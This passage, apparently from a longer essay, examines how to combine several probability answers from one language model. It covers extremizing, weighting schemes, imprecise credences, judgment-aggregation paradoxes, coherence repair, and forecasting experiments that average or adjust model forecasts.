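pooled estimate = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

In the coin example the prior is 1/2, and d = 1.5 turns 2/3 into 3/4. Moving a pooled probability toward 0 or 1 is called extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains that each forecaster is cautious because they lack evidence that others have. Averaging preserves all this caution, although the group as a whole knows more than any of its members.

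Their other reason is that random error near the ends of the scale has more room to move a report toward the middle than away from it. Suppose someone's credence is 0.95 and their reports are off by 1 in log-odds, equally often in each direction. They report 0.98 or 0.87, which average 0.93. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.95, and Baron and colleagues agree that this distortion arguably disappears with logarithmic pooling. Both rules still need an adjustment for separate evidence.

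How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose they have the same prior, and their further evidence is independent given whether regulators approve the drug. We can then start from the prior's log-odds and add the amount by which each forecaster's log-odds differ from it. With a prior of 0.50, two answers of 0.60 combine to give 0.69, and four give 0.84. Dietrich and List call the general rule multiplicative pooling and recommend it for private evidence. They recommend logarithmic pooling for opinions based entirely on shared evidence.

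The starting point for extremizing also matters. Many studies move the average away from one half, but Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue for moving it away from the base rate. If it rains in Phoenix on 10 percent of days, a forecast of 40 percent is more extreme than one of 30 percent because it is farther from the base rate, even though it is closer to one half. Suppose regulators approve nine in ten drugs at this stage, the invented figure used earlier. Two forecasters who each say 0.60 have then both seen evidence against the drug. If their evidence is independent, together it justifies a probability of only 0.20, but extremizing away from one half would raise the forecast above 0.60.

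Neyman and Roughgarden studied how well a fixed rule can do when the user does not know how the experts' evidence overlaps. They assumed, roughly, that each additional piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. Under this assumption, averaging two experts' probabilities guarantees 70.6 percent of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could achieve. If the user knows the prior, extremizing the average by a suitable fixed amount raises the guarantee to 76.0 percent. No rule can guarantee more under the same conditions.

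Without an assumption like this, no rule can guarantee any improvement. In one of their examples, two experts each see a different random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Both experts always report one half, although their two bits together determine the outcome.

### Several answers from the same weights

Repeated replies are no reason to extremize, because a model that answers the drug question in two conversations uses the same weights and the same file each time. If those answers counted as separate evidence, a user could reach near-certainty by repeating the question. With a prior of 0.50, 25 replies of 0.60 would justify a probability of 0.99996, although the model had received no new information after the first.

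Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, contrast two explanations of why forecasters disagree. They may have different information, or they may all be estimating the same number with random error. Satopää and colleagues find the second explanation implausible for people, because at best it describes forecasters who all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. That description fits one model answering the same question repeatedly fairly well, so averaging is appropriate there, using probabilities if the errors are symmetric in probability and log-odds if they are symmetric in log-odds.

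However, a model does not always use the same evidence each time it answers, even if its weights are the same. Satopää and colleagues count only the information that a forecaster uses, so two people who hear the same speech can have different information if one attends to the content and the other to the audience. Likewise, a model that reasons before answering might concentrate on the drug's side effects in one conversation and on its benefits in the next. If it can search the web, it might also find different documents each time. Such answers could justify some extremizing, but probably not much, because what the model learned in training affects them all. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that shared information reduces the appropriate amount of extremizing and can even make it right to move the average toward the base rate instead.

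A user with a record of past outcomes can choose the amount of extremizing that would have predicted them best. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that this adds a free parameter. The objection is more serious when the user wants to find the model's belief, because there is no record of its true beliefs to fit the parameter to. When extremizing improves a forecast, it does so by estimating what someone with all the evidence would think. If the model considered only the side effects in one conversation and only the benefits in another, the extremized number could be a good forecast without being what the model believed in either.

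### Where the weights could come from

With equal weights, the pooled probability depends on how many prompts of each kind the user writes. If the user asks about approval once and gets 0.60, then asks about non-approval in three wordings that each imply a 0.45 probability of approval, the linear pool is 0.49. With one question of each kind, it is 0.53. Averaging within each kind of question first would avoid this, but the user would then have to decide which questions count as the same kind.

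Weights are often based on past accuracy. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine forecasts from different language models, giving each model a coefficient learned from questions with known outcomes. The coefficients cannot be negative but need not sum to 1, so learning them also determines how far to extremize. Under logarithmic pooling, two answers of 0.60 remain at 0.60 if each has a coefficient of one half, and become 0.69 if each has a coefficient of 1. A user could also learn coefficients for different wordings of a question to one model. But, as with characters weighted by their accuracy, the result would be a forecast and not necessarily the model's belief. If a model is overconfident about new drugs, the most accurate wording may be one that happens to cancel its overconfidence.

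Weights based on consistency suit the purpose better. If several answers measure one number without bias and with independent errors, the most precise linear pool weights each answer by the inverse of its error's variance. Suppose answers to the plain question typically vary by 0.05 and answers about non-approval by 0.10. The variances are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the pool of 0.60 and 0.45 is 0.57. The weakness is the assumption of no bias, because a wording that always produces the same wrong number would have zero variance and get all the weight. This could happen in practice, since the model that Andrews and Sarkar tested repeated itself exactly on nearly every question while remaining incoherent. The method also assumes that there is one underlying number, so its result is not evidence that one exists.

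What a pooled probability measures depends on how the weights were chosen, so readers can't interpret it unless the user who reports it explains the weights. Equal weights produce a summary of the sample of prompts. Weighting by past accuracy is meant to produce the best forecast, and weighting by consistency is meant to recover an underlying number, assuming one exists. Weights from the persona selection model would reflect who is likely to be speaking.

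### Keeping the whole set of answers

Instead of pooling, a user could represent the model's opinion by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. The set can contain only the model's answers, here 0.45 and 0.60, or every value between them as well. Elkin and Pettigrew interpret the ends of the range as prices. Someone with an imprecise credence from 0.45 to 0.60 would pay up to $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if regulators approve the drug, and would sell one for $0.60 or more. At prices in between, they would do neither. They would pay at most $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if regulators don't approve it. They would therefore pay at most $0.85 for both tickets, so the bettor who made $0.15 from the model's original answers could no longer do so.

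Imprecise credences also avoid the conflict between the axioms. In the advisory panel example, the answers 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.50 and 0.94 after the vote. Because they are never pooled, the result can't depend on whether pooling happens before or after the vote. Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping only the original opinions satisfies every axiom they consider. Including all the opinions between them satisfies every axiom except the one about unrelated events, because the added opinions are linear pools.

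A set of probabilities can be too wide to be useful. If the reviewer and the investor count, the range is 0.30 to 0.80. Each further prompt can widen the range but never narrow it, and one odd answer at each end could stretch it to 0.01 to 0.99. Elkin and Pettigrew raise this problem for groups that include an extremist, and see no settled way to give such members less weight. For a model, the user would have to go back to deciding which prompts count. A set is also harder to score against what happens. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, several impossibility results show that no accuracy measure for imprecise credences has the property that makes the Brier score useful, which is that people expect the best score from reporting what they actually think.

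Betting behavior gives another reason not to read a range of answers as an imprecise credence. A person with such a credence has no opinion more precise than the range, so they should hesitate to buy or refuse a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true whenever its price falls inside the range. But a model that always implies 0.60 under one wording and 0.45 under another might, without hesitating, buy a $0.50 ticket after the first wording and refuse it after the second. It would then behave more as if it had two precise opinions than one vague opinion. Experimenters could check this by offering bets at prices inside the range under many wordings, although a model might also refuse because it is averse to betting.

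### The assumption of several believers

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), a standard review of the field, describes pooling as aggregating the opinions of several experts. The theorems assume that each expert provides a coherent set of probabilities for every event under discussion, but asking a model a question in one wording yields only a single number. To apply the theorems, the user would have to treat "the model when asked plainly" as an expert with a probability for every event, even though the model's answers to plain questions are often incoherent with one another.

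The arguments for the axioms also depend on the opinions coming from several people. Dietrich and List link eventwise independence to the democratic idea that individual opinions on an issue should determine the collective opinion on it. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence. The fairness justification doesn't carry over to two wordings of a question, because wordings have no claim to fair treatment. Dietrich and List defend unanimity preservation by arguing that when people have the same information and interpret it the same way, the group has no reason to hold a different opinion. But when one model gives the same answer twice, the agreement may only show that the same bias affected both answers.

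Dietrich and List mention a case with only one person, who is deciding whether to go on a mountain hike and tries to reconcile the conflicting opinions of different "selves" about its safety. Even there, each self has its own opinion. That might be true of the reviewer and the investor, if they have beliefs at all, but it is not true of the answers of 0.60 and 0.45, which come from one speaker asked about the same event in two ways.

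If those two answers are noisy reports of one credence, the user is trying to estimate that credence, and the right rule depends on how the errors arise. If the answers come from separate believers, the pooled probability is a compromise that none of them need accept. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which people adopt only when acting for the group, from a consensus, which they each hold as their own opinion. A developer could produce something like a consensus by training the model to imply 0.53 however the user asks the question. The model might then believe 0.53, but that would not show that it held this belief before the training.

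## Pooling across logically linked questions

When a user asks a model about several logically linked events in several wordings, the answers can conflict between wordings and within one wording. Pooling the answers can create a contradiction even in the simplest case, where every answer is yes or no and the answers to each wording are consistent with each other.

### Consistent answers with a contradictory majority

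Suppose a user asks a model whether a drug is effective, whether it is safe, and whether it is both, and words these questions in three different ways.

| Wording | Effective? | Safe? | Effective and safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each wording produces consistent answers, but the majority answers are that the drug is effective, that it is safe, and that it is not both effective and safe. This is the discursive dilemma, the starting point of judgment aggregation, the theory of combining yes/no judgments on linked propositions. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) traces versions of it to 1922 and illustrates it with a court case. Most of the judges find that there was a valid contract, and most find that the defendant broke it, but most find the defendant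 not liable because only one judge accepts both points.

Grandi also shows which links between questions can cause the problem. Any link can be written as a list of "or" statements that must all be true. Majority answers are guaranteed to be consistent if and only if the link can be written with at most two parts in each statement. Majority answers to a question and its negation are therefore always consistent, since the link is "approved or not approved" together with "not approved or not not-approved". The same holds for nested events, because "if pharmacies stock the approved drug, regulators have approved it" means "not stocked or approved". The link in the table needs a statement with three parts: "not effective, or not safe, or both effective and safe".

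Taking the majority answer to each question separately can produce contradictory beliefs. If the model answers "approved" to one wording, "rejected" to another and "still under review" to a third, each outcome gets one yes and two noes. The majority then rejects all three, although one of them must be true. The same problem can arise when a user asks which of two drugs is more likely to win approval, for each pair among X, Y and Z. The majority answers may rank X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, an order that no probabilities could produce. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same cycle in voting in 1785.

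### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing the majority with another rule does not solve the problem. Their theorem applies when the questions include two logically independent propositions, their conjunction and the negations of these, and when there are at least two sets of answers to combine. No rule then meets all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
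|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any sets of answers that are each complete and consistent |
| Collective rationality | The combined answers are also complete and consistent |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which wording produced which set of answers |
| Systematicity | The combined answer on a proposition depends only on the answers about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition |

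The drug table is enough to prove this for three wordings. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on how many wordings support it. Two wordings each support "effective", "safe" and "not both". If two are enough, the rule accepts all three propositions, which contradict each other. If two are not enough, the rule accepts "not effective", "not safe" and "both effective and safe", because it must accept either each proposition or its negation. These also contradict each other.

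### Giving up one of the conditions

One option is to take the majority answer on each premise, effectiveness and safety, and deduce that the drug is both effective and safe. This gives up systematicity because it ignores the answers about the conjunction, and its conclusion contradicts the model's answers to two of the three wordings.

Logic does not determine which questions are the premises. A user who settles "effective" and "both" by majority gets yes and no, and must deduce that the drug is unsafe. A user who settles "safe" and "both" must deduce that it is ineffective. Together with the choice to settle "safe" and "effective", these choices produce the same three sets of answers that the model gave.

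A user might choose the questions that the model answers best as premises. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tested whether models' estimates obey the law of total probability and found that combining estimates for subpopulations worked better than asking about the whole population. But this may depend on the model, since in Potash's most inconsistent cases the implied figure was usually better for Gemini 3.8 Flash and usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5. Even if the chosen answers are more accurate, they may not reveal the model's belief.

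Another option is to choose the consistent set of answers with the smallest total distance from the sets the model gave. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018), computer scientists first studied this method for merging beliefs, and Gabriella Pigozzi brought it into judgment aggregation in 2006. If distance is the number of answers that differ, each of the three wordings' sets is two answers away from each of the other two, for a total of four. Answering no to everything has a total of five. The three sets therefore tie, and the user needs another reason to choose between them. This method also gives up systematicity, because the result for one question can depend on the answers to the others.

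The user could instead drop anonymity and always follow one wording, but this again requires a reason to trust that wording over the others.

### Averages and thresholds

Averaging avoids the contradiction. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the averages are 0.67 for "effective", 0.67 for "safe" and 0.33 for "both". These are coherent because they follow from giving probability one third to each of three cases: the drug is both effective and safe, only effective, or only safe. An average of coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent, because an average of the distributions behind them is itself a distribution. Equal-weight averaging also treats all wordings and all questions alike, so it satisfies close counterparts of all four conditions. The impossibility comes from requiring each combined answer to be yes or no.

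The contradiction returns if the user converts the averages to yes-or-no answers with a threshold of 0.5, because the two probabilities of 0.67 become yes and the 0.33 becomes no, as in the majority row. Accepting only propositions with a probability above two thirds prevents this. At most two of the propositions "effective", "safe" and "not both" can be true together, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 2 and cannot all exceed two thirds. In this case, however, the user would accept none of the three and leave every question open. For 100 propositions that cannot all be true, the threshold would have to be 0.99.

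Thresholds can also make a model's yes/no answers to linked questions contradictory even when its credences are coherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the drug is effective and 0.6 that it is safe, and treats these as independent, so that its credence in both is 0.36. If it says yes whenever its credence exceeds one half, it will say that the drug is effective and that it is safe, but deny that it is both. The averages above are not credences, since a yes doesn't show how far a credence is above one half. A user who wants credences is better off asking for probabilities.

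### Repairing incoherent probabilities

When a model states its probabilities, its answers under each wording may again be incoherent, and averaging across wordings usually will not fix this. Coherence repair replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and distance is the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. The repair slightly reduces the total error (the summed Brier score of the two answers) whatever happens, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event occurs and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not.

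In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi suggested a way to repair and pool probabilities in one step. As Pettigrew describes it, their method looks for the single coherent set of probabilities with the smallest average squared distance from all the sources' answers.

The method extends to sources that answer different questions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, notes that group members may have opinions on sets of propositions that overlap a lot, a little or not at all. Suppose a user obtains 0.7 for "effective" from one wording, 0.4 for "safe" from another and 0.5 for "both" from a third. Each answer is coherent alone, but together they are incoherent because "both" is more probable than "safe". Measuring distance only over the answers given, the nearest coherent set is 0.7 for "effective", 0.45 for "safe" and 0.45 for "both".

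*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examines conflicts between answers in systems that send different questions to different specialist components. Calibrating each component separately doesn't reveal these conflicts, because each answer can be faultless by itself. The paper measures the conflict as the distance from the combined answers to the nearest coherent set of answers, and corrects the answers by replacing them with that set.

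### Why repair lowers the total error

Joyce's argument for coherence relies on this kind of improvement in squared error. A more general theorem covers proper scoring rules, which are penalties, such as the Brier score, that forecasters expect to minimize by reporting their actual credence. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this property with someone whose credence is 0.6. This person expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper penalty, because the same person would expect to reduce it from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65.

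Predd and colleagues proved that for every continuous proper scoring rule:

- if a set of probabilities is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome;
- if a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The first part follows from geometry. Each pair of probabilities for an event and its negation is a point in a square. The possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line between them. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.5) to this line meets it at a right angle, at (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from either corner to the original point equals the squared distance from that corner to the repaired point plus 0.005, the squared length of the path. The Brier totals are these squared distances from the corners, so both fell by exactly 0.005.

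With more questions, the coherent sets are all the weighted averages of the possible truths. Every proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, d, and the penalty for a forecast is its distance from the truth plus an amount that does not depend on the forecast. For the nearest coherent set,

d(truth, repaired) ≤ d(truth, original) − d(repaired, original)

so the repair lowers the penalty by at least the distance between the repaired and original answers. (If the scoring rule allows infinite penalties, answers of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment.) The second part of the theorem follows from the definition of a proper rule. Someone whose credences match a coherent set expects a lower penalty from it than from any other set, which would be impossible if the other set did at least as well in every outcome.

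Pooling the probabilities for two wordings of one question is a special case of repair, because the nearest coherent set of probabilities must give both wordings the same value. Measuring nearness by squared distance therefore leads to linear pooling, and measuring it by Kullback–Leibler divergence leads to logarithmic pooling.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which the nearest coherent set is unique for a given distance measure. But other coherent sets may also improve on the original in every outcome. In an example adapted from Predd and colleagues, a model gives the drug a 0.55 probability of being "approved" and a 0.95 probability of being "approved and in pharmacies". The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.75, but the pair 0.90 and 0.60 also has a lower Brier total than the original in every outcome.

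| Outcome | Original: 0.55 and 0.95 | Nearest: 0.75 and 0.75 | Alternative: 0.90 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and in pharmacies | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Approved, not in pharmacies | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Not approved | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

The theorem gives a reason to abandon the original pair but does not determine which pair should replace it. The nearest pair does better than the alternative in two of the three outcomes and worse in the third.

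### Whether to repair or pool first

A user with several incoherent sets of probabilities can repair each set and then pool them, or pool them first and repair the result. Pettigrew asks when the order matters. In his example, two influenza experts, Amira and Benito, consider whether the next pandemic will come in a certain year. Amira's credences are 0.5 that it will and 0.1 that it won't, and Benito's are 0.2 and 0.6. One language model could give both pairs of numbers if asked in two wordings.

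Pettigrew compares two kinds of repair. Minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to every credence, which gives Amira 0.70 and 0.30. Minimizing a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies every credence by the same factor, which gives her 0.83 and 0.17. Benito's repaired credence that the pandemic will come is 0.30 with the first method and 0.25 with the second. With weights of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito, the combined credence is as follows.

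| Pooling rule | Repair | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add the same amount | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Multiply by the same factor | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Logarithmic | Add the same amount | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| Logarithmic | Multiply by the same factor | 0.496 | 0.496 |

Repairing the answers before or after pooling gives the same result when linear pooling is paired with squared distance, or logarithmic pooling with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Doing both in one step, as Osherson and Vardi suggested, also gives that result. Pettigrew proves that these are the only matching pairs within a broad family of distances, at least for credences in a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Most of these distances depend on the direction of measurement. If the user measures from the original answers to the coherent set rather than the reverse, squared distance still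 matches linear pooling, but no distance in the family matches logarithmic pooling.

These results extend arguments that someone already accepts, so a user with a good reason to pool linearly also has a reason to repair by squared distance. Pettigrew does not claim that the results favor either pair. A user who mixes the two approaches has to choose whether to pool or repair first, and in the second row of the table that choice changes the answer by about 0.04.

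### Repairing real forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to test whether repair makes a language model a better forecaster. It takes a question, generates logically linked ones, and asks the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, about each in a separate query. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the probability for the original question. Paleka and colleagues repeated the process up to four times, each time treating the repaired forecaster as the underlying model.

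Repair made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used in the repair. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for a check based on the law of total probability. Repairing for both negation and paraphrase improved consistency on both. But the forecaster did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried only a few versions because repeated repair is expensive, so these results are preliminary.

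The repaired forecasts can conflict even on the consistency check chosen for the repair. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the system combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65. Each repair is sound by itself, but each uses a different pair of questions, so two questions with the same meaning still get different probabilities.

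The failure to improve accuracy is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty for the whole set of questions but not for any single question. When probabilities of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation become 0.55 and 0.45, and the event happens, the squared error on the negation falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. But the error on the original question rises from 0.16 to about 0.20, so a system that returns only that answer would have made its forecast worse.

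Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example with two linked questions. A model puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 percent of the vote at 0.40, and the chance that they win by at least 5 percent at 0.50. Replacing these answers with the nearest coherent pair changes both to 0.45. If the correct probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40, this repair improves both answers. If they were 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was already right and the repair makes it wrong. The repair is the same in both cases because it uses only the model's two probabilities.

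Yuan and colleagues therefore tried using the reasoning behind the probabilities as well. They used GPT-5.1 with web search as the forecaster and tested on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Another model wrote linked questions for each one to form groups of about seven. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and produce a new probability for each question. The table compares this model with other methods. The Brier scores cover only the original questions, and the last column covers sets of probabilities that should sum to 1.

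| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model with no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |

Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved accuracy only slightly. The trained model improved accuracy much more, mostly because of the reasoning. Without reasoning, it improved accuracy no more than this repair did. Training the model to be consistent made it more consistent but had no detectable effect on its accuracy.

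Averaging ten forecasts reduced the squared error on negations by 76 percent, so most of that error was variation between runs. For lists of three or more alternatives, averaging reduced the squared error by only 21 percent, so most of that error persisted across runs. GPT-5.1 could find different documents in each search, so some of the variation may reflect different evidence. The user still has to choose how to repair the inconsistencies that persist.

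### Recovering a belief or constructing one

Repairing incoherent answers moves them closer, in total, to every coherent set of credences, because the inequality behind the dominance theorem holds for all of them, not just for the possible truths. If a model has coherent credences and its answers distort them, the repaired answers are closer to those credences than the original answers were, so repair can look like a way of recovering beliefs. But the repaired answers are also closer to the coherent credences of a stranger who has never read the file on the drug. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the model has coherent credences, or that the repaired numbers are those credences.

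Making reports coherent can bring them closer to the model's true credences without recovering them. An earlier example had a model with credences of 0.70 in approval, 0.50 in approval with the drug in pharmacies, and 0.20 in approval without it. Shrinkage toward one half turned these into reports of 0.66, 0.50 and 0.26. The nearest coherent set by squared distance is about 0.69, 0.47 and 0.23. This reduces the total squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0019, but it moves the second report, which was correct, from 0.50 to 0.47. Recovering the true credences required knowing how the reports had been distorted, and the repair does not use that information.

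Pettigrew instead assumes that the numbers are a person's actual credences, setting aside cases where a measurement flaw only makes someone look incoherent. If Amira really has credences of 0.5 and 0.1, the repaired pair of 0.70 and 0.30 is a recommendation about what she should believe, not a description of what she already believes. If a model's credences are incoherent in this sense, the repaired set is something the user has constructed.

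Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, list structural coherence and faithfulness as separate conditions on a model's confidence estimates. Repair guarantees structural coherence, so we learn nothing new about the model when we find that the repaired numbers are coherent.

The result also depends on which questions the user asked. In the drug case, the model gave 0.60 for approval and 0.55 for non-approval, and the nearest coherent pair by squared distance gives approval 0.525. Suppose the user also asks for the probability that regulators will have rejected the drug and the probability that they will still be reviewing it, and the model answers 0.30 to each. The nearest coherent set for all four answers gives approval 0.50. If the model has a single underlying distribution, the new answers may be useful evidence about it, and the estimate should settle down as the user adds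 more questions. Otherwise, the estimate may keep changing with every new group of questions.

We can partly check a repair of the model's separate answers by asking it all the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence fell when one query asked about an event and its complement, but rose when one query asked about two events with a looser logical connection. This suggests that the model uses obvious logical links when the query includes them, rather than that longer queries help in general. If its joint answers matched the repaired ones, that would be some evidence that both reflect the same distribution. They did not match in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.1's own reconciliation made the forecasts less accurate, while the nearest coherent set made them more accurate, although both satisfied every constraint. However, the researchers had asked GPT-5.1 to reassess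 the events and not just to adjust the numbers, so its underlying estimates may have changed.

How much the choice of repair matters depends on how incoherent the answers are. Suppose a model gives 0.60 for approval and 0.55 for no approval. Adding the same amount to both so that they sum to 1 gives approval 0.525, and multiplying both by the same factor gives 0.522, so a user can report 0.52 without justifying either method. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.1, the two repairs give 0.70 and 0.83, and the answers alone provide no reason to prefer one repair over the other.

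## What forecasting experiments show about pooled answers

When a model's answers give no reason to prefer one way of combining them, a user can check which combination comes closest to what happens. Psychologists tested people's guesses this way before anyone tested language models, and their results help explain the later results from models.

### Averaging one person's guesses

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions about percentages, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses had a lower error than either guess alone, even though the second was worse than the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) gives the mean squared errors as 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for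 the average. When people gave their second guess three weeks later, the errors were 542, 610 and 447.

Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plan they had registered in advance. Averaging again helped, whether people made their second guess immediately or three weeks later. The benefit of waiting is less certain. Zwaan (2014), in a blog post about the replication, notes that the gain over the first guess was not significantly larger after the delay.

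Asking the same person again helps less than asking someone else, according to several studies cited in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, including one by Ariely and colleagues in 2000. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig made one person's second estimate more useful by telling people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then estimate again. Simply guessing again did little, according to Boing Boing (2009). Answering from another person's perspective also helps, but in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* the resulting averages were no better than averages of two people's own estimates.

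Repeated guesses help less because they share errors. Suppose the errors of n answers each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² for the separate errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, averaging ten answers leaves 10 percent of the variance of a single answer. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.8, it leaves 82 percent (0.8 + 0.02), about the same as averaging 1.2 independent answers. Adding more answers can't reduce the variance below 80 percent.

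Averaging two guesses leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of the mean squared error of a single guess, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, counting any shared bias as correlation. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, averaging two immediate guesses left 85 percent of the error, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.70. When the second guess came three weeks later, averaging left 78 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.55. If further guesses in one sitting were as correlated as the first two, averaging any number of them would remove at most about 30 percent of the mean squared error.

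### Asking one model again

Pooling repeated runs also improves language models' forecasts, but not by much. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that runs a model several times on each question, with each run searching the news independently. They mostly used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 3.6 percent, from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Taking the median did about as well. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the score improved sharply over the first five runs and only modestly over the next ten.

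This gain of 0.0042 equals the variance of the answers, so the ten answers typically lay about 0.065 from their average. The variance also implies that even an unlimited number of runs would improve the score only to about 0.1135.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. They measured each error in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so averaging 30 answers reduced squared error only as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would. Averaging 30 answers reduced absolute error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the errors had been independent and centered on the right answer, it could have reduced absolute error by 74 to 79 percent.

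The repeated answers did not influence each other, but their errors were correlated because they all scattered around a model's typical answer to the question, which was itself wrong. Raising the temperature made the answers scatter about four times as widely but hardly changed the error of their average, so more varied answers do not necessarily add information.

The same study allows a rough comparison of what users gain by repeating a prompt, varying it, and mixing models.

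| What varied | Compared with | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (30 answers to one prompt) | One answer | 1.7% |
| Temperature | Ten answers at a low temperature | About 1% at most |
| Prompt (five ways of breaking down the problem) | The same five models with one prompt | 4.6%, possibly by chance |
| Model (five of similar accuracy) | Five answers from one of them | 6.6% |

These models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and answered with their reasoning modes turned off, so stronger models may behave differently. Errors can also be more independent between runs when a model searches the web in each one, as o3 did.

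### Correcting hedged forecasts

Alur and colleagues got a larger improvement from a fixed adjustment than from averaging. They found that language models give forecasts too close to 0.5, perhaps 0.60 when 0.85 would be warranted, and that changing the prompt did little to correct this. They therefore extremized the average forecast, moving it away from 0.5, by multiplying its log-odds by √3, a value Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed. This turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. The adjustment improved the Brier score by 5.6 percent, from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

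The improvement does not show whether the model believed 0.67 and cautiously reported 0.60, or believed 0.60 and was underconfident.

The improvement reveals little about belief, as a comparison with people shows. Alur and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The multiplier that most improved the panel's score was 1.72, almost exactly √3. If the panel's median was 0.60, the adjusted forecast would be about 0.67, but this would be no reason to think anyone on the panel believed 0.67.

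### Changing the prompt

Varying the prompt could do for a model what Herzog and Hertwig's instructions did for people, but the evidence is weak. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five models a different template for breaking down the problem. One template might start from a total, for example, and another from its parts. This reduced the error by 4.6 percent, but the reduction was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six such changes. Personas made no measurable difference in the large experiment with economic forecasts.

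A method that takes less compute is to ask for several estimates in one answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a second study by Jhang (2026), tested this by asking for five estimates with weights and taking their weighted average. One question described a man who goes birdwatching nearly every weekend and asked how likely it was that he both drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

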